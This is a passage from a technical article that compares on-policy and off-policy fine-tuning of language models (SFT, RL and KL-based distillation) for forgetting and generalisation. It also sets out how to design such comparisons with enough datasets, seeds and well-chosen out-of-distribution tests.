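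The student's own outputs caused less forgetting in only three of the six cases. So with fixed datasets, it made no consistent difference whether the student or another model wrote the targets. The filter probably removed different questions from the two sets, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the targets.

RL forgot far less than either. The paper rules out two possible reasons, the penalty for moving away from the initial model and GRPO's way of scaling rewards, by removing each in turn. The second test is less convincing on arithmetic. There, the simpler algorithm without that scaling raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy by only 7.5 points, against 60.4 for GRPO, so the model may have forgotten little because it learned little. The evidence is better on general knowledge, where the simpler algorithm gained 8.6 points and lost nothing elsewhere, while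 SFT gained 11.1 and lost 38.5.

Some of the forgetting these benchmarks measure may be a change of format. After SFT on arithmetic, the same Llama model's win rate in open-ended chat fell from 41.6% to zero, which looks more like the model stopped writing chat answers than like it lost all its knowledge. *RL's Razor* checked for a deeper change by comparing the models' internal representations of Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, the similarity was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT.

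### Labels as close as possible to the student's own

*RL's Razor* proposes that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's output distribution on the new task, measured by KL divergence. The researchers tested this on a small network that had learned a little about handwritten digits and photographs of clothing. Its new task was to name any digit with the same parity as the one pictured, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all counted as correct.

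Any digit with the same parity as the one pictured counted as a correct label, so every label in both sets was correct. One set labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The other, an ideal set, drew each label from the correct digits in proportion to the network's own initial probabilities. If the network gave a picture of a 4 probabilities of 0.3 for 4, 0.2 for 8 and 0.1 for 2 (invented numbers), those labels would appear in the ratio 3:2:1. SFT on the first set made the network forget more about clothing than RL did, and SFT on the ideal set made it forget less. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL.

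In this network, therefore, training on the right mixture of correct labels reduced forgetting without a reward or fresh sampling. The label sets agreed on parity but used different digits, and the choice of digits affected what the network remembered about clothing.

This result is hard to reconcile with the table above. *RL's Razor* proves that filtering a model's outputs for correctness gives the always-correct distribution closest to the model. The students in *Retaining by Doing* that trained on their own correct outputs therefore had samples from nearly ideal targets, but they still lost up to 34.6 points. Training also moved them far from their starting point, even though the targets were close to it. The Llama student's measured KL was 39.3 after training on general knowledge, compared with 4.1 after RL.

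Two features of the training could explain this. The researchers drew only five responses per question, so a student could memorise those texts instead of learning the distribution. The learning rate was also high, at $10^{-4}$. A rate of $10^{-5}$ reduced forgetting, but the students then fell short on the trained task even after ten epochs. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama trained at only $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and still lost 38.5 points after SFT on general knowledge.

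KL is also an imperfect predictor of forgetting in these models. On general knowledge, the Llama student trained on its own outputs had a lower KL than the one trained on Llama-3.3-70B's outputs (39.3 against 48.4) but forgot more. Across all the models in that table, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52.

### How fresh the student's outputs need to be

*Retaining by Doing* also tested students that wrote a new dataset at the start of each epoch. They were at least as accurate as students trained with SFT on the larger model's outputs. They showed little or no forgetting, even though they trained for more rounds than the other SFT students, which would normally increase it. This suggests that the important difference is between outputs from the initial student and outputs from a recent version of it.

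In a related test, *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to write shorter solutions. In one arm, before each update, the student samples several solutions per question, keeps the correct ones that are at most 3,500 tokens long, and trains on them with essentially the ordinary SFT loss. In a second arm, the student writes enough solutions for 50 updates at once, trains on them for one epoch, and repeats this seven times.

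On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, the first arm quickly shortened its solutions and kept its accuracy. The second arm shortened them only modestly and became substantially less accurate. Zhao and colleagues call the second arm off-policy, but its targets were the student's own outputs, up to 50 updates old. The experiment therefore shows harm from training on older outputs and doesn't test targets written by another model.

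Other settings mattered at least as much. Dividing each solution's loss by its own length, instead of by the longest length in the batch, reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy almost to zero after about 250 updates. Sampling solutions at a temperature below 1 also made them too short and reduced accuracy. The student still generated these solutions, but they were no longer samples from the distribution that the loss trains.

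### KL direction and learning rate as confounds

The direction of KL often changes together with the author of the text. Forward KL averages over the tokens that the teacher prefers, and reverse KL over those that the student prefers:

$$D_F = \sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_S(v)}, \qquad D_R = \sum_v \pi_S(v)\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

Here $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token $v$. Suppose a teacher begins half its solutions to Beth's cookie problem with the number of dozens and half with the number of cookies per batch, while the student begins 99.9% of its solutions with dozens. Treating each opening as one token, forward KL is 2.76 and reverse KL is 0.69. Forward KL is high because the student rarely begins with cookies per batch, which the teacher does half the time. Reverse KL is lower because the teacher also often begins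 with dozens, the student's usual opening.

*Retaining by Doing* explains the difference in forgetting between SFT and RL by the KL divergence each minimises. SFT minimises forward KL, while RL with a penalty for leaving the initial model minimises reverse KL. In the paper's simulation, the model is a curve with two humps, one for old skills and one for the new task. By the time the model had learned 90% of the new task, training with forward KL had reduced its overlap with the old hump by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, while training with reverse KL had left the old hump nearly intact.

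The forward run used a learning rate 15 times as high, because it failed to learn the new task at the lower rate. It also drew its samples from the new task, while the reverse run drew them from the model. The simulation therefore varied the direction of the KL, the learning rate and the source of the samples all at once. With a single hump and equal learning rates, the overlap fell more under reverse KL (0.70) than under forward KL (0.64), the opposite of the earlier result. Reverse KL also caused forgetting once the new task was far from anything the model already did.

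### One loss with two sources of text

Piskorz and colleagues vary these factors independently. A student learns to match a frozen teacher's next-token probabilities along a text $y$:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n}),\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

The model $\rho$ that writes the text can be the student or the teacher, and the divergence $D$ can be forward or reverse KL. The teacher's probabilities are the targets in every arm, so the choice of writer affects only the positions at which the student receives those targets. Student-written text is not filtered for mistakes, so many of its positions come after one. The update does not account for how a change in the student would change the text.

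The main experiments trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on medical questions, science questions, and Countdown, a task in which the student combines three numbers to reach a target number (for example, 15 + 2 × 5 = 25). For each task, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher. They then gave each student 150 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ or $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and ran every combination with three seeds.

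The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% with either kind of text and at either learning rate, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. To measure forgetting, the researchers averaged scores on seven benchmarks of other skills, such as programming and following instructions. This average changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher rate with either kind of text. With forward KL, the lower rate avoided most of the forgetting with almost no loss of accuracy.

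The learning rate also explains much of another supposed benefit of on-policy training, that it changes fewer parameters. At the lower rate, 85.3% to 89.6% of parameters moved by less than one millionth, compared with 51.9% to 60.0% at the higher rate. Training on teacher-written text kept at least as many parameters below that threshold as training on student-written text did. *RL's Razor* found that such sparse changes came from rounding in a low-precision number format and disappeared when training used a more precise one.

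These results weaken the claim about forgetting, but they don't refute the earlier comparisons. Every student here received detailed guidance from a teacher at each token instead of a plain reward. The four smaller-model comparisons with SFT, RL or fixed outputs may also depend on how long students train on each text, which this experiment did not vary.

### The temperature of the text

In the main experiments, students wrote at temperature 1 and teachers at 0.5, because the teachers' text sometimes degenerated at 1. The author and the temperature therefore changed together. Piskorz and colleagues swapped the two temperatures on the medical questions, which makes it possible to compare authors at the same temperature. The table gives accuracy in percent:

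| KL and learning rate | Student writes, temp. 1 | Teacher writes, temp. 1 | Student writes, temp. 0.5 | Teacher writes, temp. 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, low | 67.0 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Forward, high | 55.7 | 60.7 | 63.0 | 62.8 |
| Reverse, low | 69.3 | 27.0 | 67.5 | 5.7 |
| Reverse, high | 59.3 | 60.3 | 36.0 | 46.0 |

The main experiments compare the second column of the table with the last. For reverse KL at the high learning rate, student-written text is 13 points ahead in that comparison, but 1 or 10 points behind when the temperatures are equal, depending on the temperature. Only reverse KL at the low learning rate gives student-written text a clear lead at both temperatures. Some of the reverse-KL scores varied widely between seeds, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the table shows that a difference in sampling settings can easily be mistaken for an effect of which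 model wrote the text.

### Why reverse KL depends on who writes

The gradients help to explain this pattern. For the student's score $z_v$ for token $v$ before conversion to probabilities,

$$\frac{\partial D_F}{\partial z_v} = \pi_S(v) - \pi_T(v), \qquad \frac{\partial D_R}{\partial z_v} = \pi_S(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)} - D_R\right]$$

In the example with Beth's problem, the forward KL gradient for the opening that the student rarely uses is −0.499, while the reverse KL gradient is about −0.007. Reverse KL therefore does almost nothing to teach the student a habit it lacks, even where the teacher's text shows that habit.

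The opposite problem arises when the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher gives almost none. If the student divides its probability equally between two tokens and the teacher gives one of them a probability of one in a million, the forward-KL gradient for that token is 0.5 and the reverse-KL gradient is 3.5. At one in a trillion, the forward gradient is still 0.5, but the reverse gradient rises to 6.9. Piskorz and colleagues prove that a small change in the text changes the forward-KL update by at most a proportional amount, provided the student's scores don't depend too steeply on its parameters, a guarantee that reverse KL lacks.

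Their main experiments limited the size of each update's gradient, which could have hidden differences between student-written and teacher-written text. When they removed the limit, accuracy with reverse KL fell substantially, but neither kind of text had a consistent advantage. The pattern also held when they estimated each KL from a single sampled token. With forward KL and teacher-written text, training on this estimate amounts to ordinary SFT on the teacher's outputs.

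To test more than two sources, they mixed the models' probabilities:

$$\pi_\lambda(v) \propto \pi_S(v)^{(1+\lambda)/2}\,\pi_T(v)^{(1-\lambda)/2}$$

The student writes the targets at $\lambda = 1$ and the teacher writes them at $\lambda = -1$. Values beyond these exaggerate the differences between the two. With forward KL, accuracy on three-number Countdown stayed above 80% across the whole range of $\lambda$, and at the lower learning rate it varied by only 5.2 points. With reverse KL at that rate, accuracy was high on the student's side of the range and fell towards the teacher's. Forgetting hardly changed with $\lambda$.

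Students with equal scores had trained on different kinds of text. Under forward KL, student-written text on the medical and science questions became largely incoherent early in training, and both the student and the teacher spread their probability over a huge number of tokens. The loss on this text was low because the student matched the teacher's uncertainty. The openings of the outputs improved first, which gave the teacher sensible text to continue, and the coherent part then grew longer. The loss and final accuracy alone would not reveal these changes.

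### Harder problems and later reinforcement learning

Student-written text did help on unfamiliar problems. Piskorz and colleagues gave four-number Countdown problems to the students trained on three-number ones. At the lower learning rate, students trained on student-favoured text scored 10% to 15% higher than those trained on teacher-favoured text, under both forward and reverse KL. A student from the Qwen family showed a similar trend in a single run.

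I think this is the strongest evidence here for the claim about generalisation. Accuracy rose gradually along the spectrum, which would be unlikely if one odd dataset were responsible, and both models contributed to the text at temperature 1. Forward KL is especially informative because the two kinds of text gave similar results on familiar problems but different results on harder ones.

One plausible reason is that student-written text gives the student practice with mistakes. A student working on four numbers will often start badly, and only student-written text shows it what the teacher would do next. Ostrovski and colleagues found a similar problem in games, where an agent that learned from a frozen copy's play could not correct its own errors. Piskorz and colleagues did not test this explanation. A test could have the student write a few tokens and the teacher write most of the text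 after them, varying whether the student's tokens contain a mistake.

On a mathematics dataset with much longer solutions, training on student-written text also gave higher scores on average at the same KL direction and learning rate. The evidence is weaker because each condition had one run, and each score is the student's best on the test set during training. All scores were between 53.3% and 59.0%, compared with 53.1% before training.

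The advantage on four-number problems did not reliably last through further training. After 300 updates of RL on such problems, the best students were among those trained on teacher-written text, although they had started near zero. The students that had used reverse KL at the lower learning rate improved quickly and then collapsed. A developer who plans to use RL therefore can't choose the source of text by which student is ahead before RL.

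### A teacher that speaks Spanish

The author of the text can also affect habits that have nothing to do with accuracy. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason only in Spanish while it guided a student on science questions, then measured how often the student answered in Spanish:

| | Student writes | Teacher writes |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Mostly Spanish | Mostly Spanish |
| Reverse KL | Mostly English | Mostly Spanish |

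Student-written text prevented the change only when combined with reverse KL. The proposed explanation is that once an answer has begun in English, an English continuation is still fairly likely under the teacher. Reverse KL lets the student keep producing that continuation, while forward KL pushes it towards the Spanish words that are also likely under the teacher. Teacher-written answers are already in Spanish, so an English continuation would be unlikely.

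Logs of training text can leave out what a student is being trained to do, as the top-left cell shows. That student wrote all its own text, so its first outputs could have been entirely in English, and an audit of them would then have found no Spanish. The Spanish was in the teacher's next-token probabilities, which people don't normally read.

### Matching the outputs themselves

Most of these studies match the objective or the filter but not the text. The comparisons that come closer to matching the text change something else:

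| Comparison | What is the same | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–0 Reinforce and SFT in *RL's Razor* | Use of correct outputs only | Author, freshness, questions that contribute |
| RL and SFT on an RL-trained network's outputs in *RL's Razor* | Final label distribution, approximately | Objective, freshness |
| Two fixed datasets in *Retaining by Doing* | Loss and filter | Text, questions that survive the filter |
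| RL and SFT on its outputs in *Retaining by Doing* | Source of the outputs | Objective |
| Fresh and older outputs in Zhao and colleagues | Loss, filter and number of questions | Freshness, and so the text |
| Student-written and teacher-written text in Piskorz and colleagues | Loss, learning rate and teacher | Text, and often its temperature |
| Forward and reverse KL on teacher-written text in Piskorz and colleagues | Distribution of the text | Objective |
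| Active and passive agents in Ostrovski and colleagues | Batches and their order | Initial parameters |

Tasks with one short correct answer $y^*$ offer the simplest way to match the text. If a student samples answers and learns only from correct ones, the gradient that Zelikman and colleagues gave for filtered self-training reduces, for each question, to

$$\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

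When answers have no wording or steps to vary, on-policy training has the same gradient as SFT on the same answer, multiplied by a factor that is larger for questions the student answers correctly more often. This makes it equivalent to SFT with larger weights on those questions. An experimenter can add those weights to the SFT arm and update them as the student learns. If on-policy training then has no advantage, its original advantage came from the weighting of questions. These tasks can't be used to test the effects of wording or steps.

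For longer outputs, both students could train on one shared pool of text written by several models, with every output weighted equally for the first student and by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/q(y \mid x)$ for the second, where $q$ is the probability that the pool's generators gave the output. On average, this weighting reproduces training on the second student's own outputs, but it works only if the pool contains the kinds of output that student would write, and only for fairly short ones. If the student gives each of 100 tokens a probability 10% higher than the generators did, the output's weight is almost 14,000, and a few outputs dominate the training.

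A replay experiment avoids weights of this kind. One student trains on its own outputs, and the experimenter saves every batch. A second student with different initial parameters then trains on the same batches in the same order. The text is on-policy for the first student and off-policy for the second, as with Ostrovski and colleagues' active and passive agents. The nearest result for language models is the SFT run on RL outputs in *Retaining by Doing*, but that run also changed the objective, so it can't isolate the effect of changing the student.

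A single replay has an obvious weakness, because the second student may simply be a worse learner. The remedy is to run it in both directions. Let $Y(i, j)$ be the out-of-distribution score of student $i$ after training on student $j$'s log. Then

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[Y(1,1) + Y(2,2)\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[Y(1,2) + Y(2,1)\right]$$

Each student and each log appears once in the own-log runs and once in the swapped runs, so a generally better student or log raises both averages equally. In a made-up example, two students score 60 and 50 after training on their own logs, and 54 and 48 after training on each other's. The average advantage of training on one's own log is then 4 points, even though the first student scores 8 points higher than the second on average.

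Distillation suits this design because the log can include the teacher's probabilities at every position, so both students receive identical targets. With RL, the log must also include the weight of each output, and negative weights could make training unstable. *RL's Razor* found this instability when directly lowering the probability of another model's wrong outputs, so a first replay should use only correct outputs. If $E$ is close to zero on harder problems but fresh student-written text still beats teacher-written text, the benefit probably comes from something in the text that other students can also use. If $E$ is large, the benefit comes from the match between the text and the student that wrote it.

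## How many datasets, seeds and test distributions a comparison needs

Comparing two procedures requires several datasets that each procedure generated independently. Experimenters often take only one dataset from each and train several students on it. If procedure A happened to produce an unusual batch of solutions, every student trained on that batch shares its effects. Averaging over more students then gives a more precise estimate for that dataset, but it can still be a poor estimate for A.

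### Variance between datasets and between training runs

Let $s_d$ be the standard deviation of scores between datasets from one procedure, and $s_t$ the standard deviation between training runs on the same dataset. With $n_d$ datasets and $n_t$ runs on each, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{s_d^2}{n_d} + \frac{s_t^2}{n_d\,n_t}$$

Extra runs shrink only the second term. Suppose $s_d$ is 8 points and $s_t$ is 3 (invented values). The standard errors for one procedure are then:

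| Datasets | Training seeds per dataset | Students | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.7 |

For a fixed number of students, it is always best to train each one on a new dataset. Cost can change that, but with these values a second seed per dataset is worth paying for only when a dataset costs more than about 14 times as much as a training run. This is unlikely when a model writes the targets, but possible when people do.

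The number experiments suggest that $s_d$ can be the larger of the two. Nief and colleagues found that the seed for generating the teacher's data mattered much more than the seed for training the student. The reverse may hold in the maze study, where new initial parameters changed the swapped-trace student's score on Drunkard's Walk mazes more than a new reassignment of the traces did, but there was only one repeat of each.

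A small pilot can estimate both quantities. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used a design with the same structure, except that pretrained models took the place of datasets. They pretrained the language model BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. The usual summary is an F statistic, which compares the variance between groups with the variance inside them. For $n_t$ runs per group, it should be about

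$$F \approx 1 + n_t\,\frac{s_d^2}{s_t^2}$$

In a task on sentence similarity, D'Amour and colleagues measured how closely the models' associations between gender and professions followed employment statistics. $F$ was 9.66, which makes $s_d$ about 0.66 times $s_t$. For accuracy at working out what a pronoun refers to, $F$ was 48.98, which makes $s_d$ about 1.5 times $s_t$. They treat these statistics as descriptive, because the assumptions behind a formal F test probably don't hold. An estimate of $s_d$ from five groups is also rough.

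What should change between datasets depends on the claim. If the claim is about one fixed list of questions, the generator can answer the same list again with a new sampling seed. If it is about mathematics problems in general, each dataset requires a new sample of questions. If it is about "decomposition", the experiment requires several prompts that ask for decomposition in different words. Giving both procedures the same sample of questions in each round makes the measured difference between them less noisy, because a lucky sample then helps both.

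### How far identical runs can diverge

Even with the dataset fixed, $s_t$ is often far larger on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small final layer. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on familiar kinds of sentence, but from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

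The standard deviation on those swapped pairs was 17 points, so the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of 24 points. Even with ten runs per procedure, the standard error of the gap would be 7.6 points, not counting variation between datasets.

Newer and larger models can behave the same way. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a language model that transcribes speech, using six seeds and identical starting weights. The share of words it got wrong varied across seeds by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in training and by 8.57 points on a collection from other sources. The seed that scored best on the familiar recordings scored worst on the other collection. For a model four times as large, trained with three seeds, the share varied by 0.06 points on the familiar recordings and 2.66 points on the other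 collection.

A larger test set doesn't remove the variation between seeds. Ginjala and colleagues expanded a test set of different accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. The uncertainty due to the choice of recordings fell by a factor of nine, but the standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22 on their measure of inequality between accents.

With a small test set, part of the apparent variation between runs is test noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, which would fall to an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test data. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation came from real differences between runs.

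Averages can also hide how scores are distributed across runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small transformers trained with different seeds tend to fall into two groups, those that generalise to longer sequences and those that don't. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models on many tasks, and success is more common in larger models. If each run has a 50% chance of success, two identical procedures with three runs each will differ by at least two successes in 22% of experiments. Listing every run's score lets readers see when runs fall into two groups.

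Seeds don't always matter this much. van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes and found that training was highly consistent, apart from some outliers. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the variance of accuracy over five seeds was 0.07 on one language task and 18.22 on another, or standard deviations of 0.3 and 4.3 points. An experimenter therefore can't assume that $s_t$ measured on one task applies to another.

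### Comparing a procedure with itself

Before comparing A with B, an experimenter can compare A with A. A generates two datasets with different seeds, both go through the same filter and rewriting as in the main experiment, and students train on each. The gap between them shows how much two students can differ when the procedure is the same. With the invented values above and two training seeds per dataset, its standard deviation is

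$$\sqrt{2\left(8^2 + \tfrac{3^2}{2}\right)} \approx 11.7 \text{ points}$$

A 10-point gap between one dataset from A and one from B would therefore be unremarkable. Splitting a single dataset from A in half takes less work than generating a second one, but the halves are smaller than the real training sets and share whatever was unusual about that generation run.

Ginjala and colleagues require two single runs to differ by more than $2.77\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and 2.77 is $1.96\sqrt{2}$. If $\sigma$ includes only the variation between training seeds, the invented values give a threshold of 8.3 points, and a 10-point gap looks real. If each run also uses a new dataset, $\sigma$ is 8.5 and the threshold rises to 23.7. Ginjala and colleagues consider their own thresholds accurate only to an order of magnitude, because they estimated $\sigma$ from six runs.

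With several datasets from each procedure, the experimenter can average the runs on each dataset and use the same label-shuffling test as for generator fingerprints, but shuffle the labels A and B among whole datasets. The test needs at least four datasets per procedure to give a two-sided p-value below 0.05. With three per procedure, the six datasets divide into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even a perfect separation gives 0.1. Four per procedure can give 0.029, and five can give 0.008. The minimum may still be too few to detect a real effect. In the example with five datasets and two seeds each, an ordinary t-test would detect a true gap of 10 points less than half the time.

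### Testing a claim of no effect

When a study finds no significant gap, the procedures may be alike or the study may be too small. An equivalence test can distinguish these cases. The experimenter chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter in practice, then tests whether the data rule out larger gaps in either direction. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

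Suppose the margin is 5 points, the observed gap is 1 point, and the estimated standard deviations match the values above:

| Design for each procedure | 90% interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 datasets, 2 seeds each | −8.7 to 10.7 | Undecided |
| 25 datasets, 2 seeds each | −2.9 to 4.9 | The procedures differ by less than 5 points |
| 1 dataset, 10 seeds | −1.3 to 3.3 | These two datasets differ by less than 5 points |

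The last design gives the narrowest interval because it leaves out the variation between datasets. The true standard error for the procedures in that design is 11.4 points, so someone who read the interval as a result about procedures would claim equivalence on the weakest evidence of the three designs.

Twenty-five datasets per procedure is a lot, and many null results in this field would probably be undecided by this standard. Using the same questions for both procedures reduces the number needed, as do larger datasets if they vary less. Widening the margin to match the noise would be a mistake, because equivalence would then be easiest to show in the noisiest experiments. The conclusion applies only to the average score on the inputs tested.

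### Choosing the shift

"Out of distribution" covers several kinds of test. For a student trained on problems like Beth's cookies, three of them would be:

| Shift | Example | What a gap between students would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Harder problems | Ten steps instead of three | The procedure affects how far the student's method extends |
| New format | The same facts in a table, or in another language | One student depends more on wording or layout |
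| Changed behaviour | A coding task with a flawed test, or a question about favourite animals | The procedure affects habits outside mathematics |

A result on one distribution shift is weak evidence about others. D'Amour and colleagues gave 100 fine-tuned models language tests that included spelling errors, negation and numerical reasoning, and found that scores on different tests were mostly weakly correlated. The benefit of student-written text on harder Countdown problems is therefore weak evidence about formats or habits.

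Whatever the shift, the test needs inputs on which the rival hypotheses predict different outputs. Suppose all of A's solutions convert dozens by multiplying by 12. A's student may have learned to read the group size from the problem, or it may have learned to multiply by 12. Larger numbers of dozens make the problems harder, but both hypotheses still predict the right answers. If Beth instead bakes four batches of two boxes with ten cookies in each, the first hypothesis predicts 5 cookies per person and the second predicts 6.

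The test McCoy and colleagues used follows this principle. Its examples target shortcuts, such as the word-overlap shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. On examples where the shortcuts give the right answer, every run scored between 93% and 100% in each category. On examples where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, scores ranged from 5% to 55%. Both sets came from outside the training distribution, but testing only on the first would have revealed almost nothing about what the models had learned.

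If two hypotheses predict different outputs on only a tenth of the test inputs, students that follow them perfectly will differ by at most 10 percentage points overall. The experimenter should therefore report results on those inputs separately, and write down each hypothesis's predicted outputs before training.

The inputs also need to be neither so easy nor so hard that all the models score about the same. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models scored between 0% and 4% on one type of passive sentence, so that category could hardly show a difference between them. In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, every seed was nearly perfect on sequences of length 30 and failed at length 60. Lengths in between might have separated the runs. A pilot with other student models can find a useful range without using up the final test.

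Testing a trained student takes much less compute than training it, so researchers can run many tests on each one. But with ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. It helps to name one main test in advance, as Ginjala and colleagues did with their main fairness measure, and to treat the others as exploratory.

### Errors in the use of out-of-distribution tests

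*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) examines how researchers used VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images. Its designers made the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test data, so that a model could not succeed by guessing from the question alone. The paper identifies three bad practices, any of which could also spoil a comparison of procedures.

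Most published methods relied on knowing how the designers had built the test. For instance, if "yes" was the usual answer in training, a method could score higher by answering mostly "no". Even a baseline that drew answers at random beat the best published methods on some types of question. Someone who writes A's generation prompt with the test in mind can give A a similar advantage, unrelated to how A produces its answers.

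Almost all the methods also used the test set to choose their settings or decide when to stop training, because VQA-CP had no separate validation set. In a comparison of procedures, this favours the student with the more erratic scores. If an experimenter reports the best of ten checkpoints whose scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 points, the reported score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. With a standard deviation of 1 point, it will be about 1.5 points too high, so two equally good students would appear to differ by about 3 points. Some researchers instead held out part of the training data, which they found adequate for choosing settings and stopping times, although it can't predict performance on the shifted test.

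The third practice was to retrain the models on a different dataset, one with more balanced answers, to show that the methods still worked on familiar inputs. Researchers then reported scores from two different models, and the retraining hid how badly the first one did on inputs like those in its own training data. In a comparison of procedures, the same trained students should take both the familiar and the unfamiliar test.
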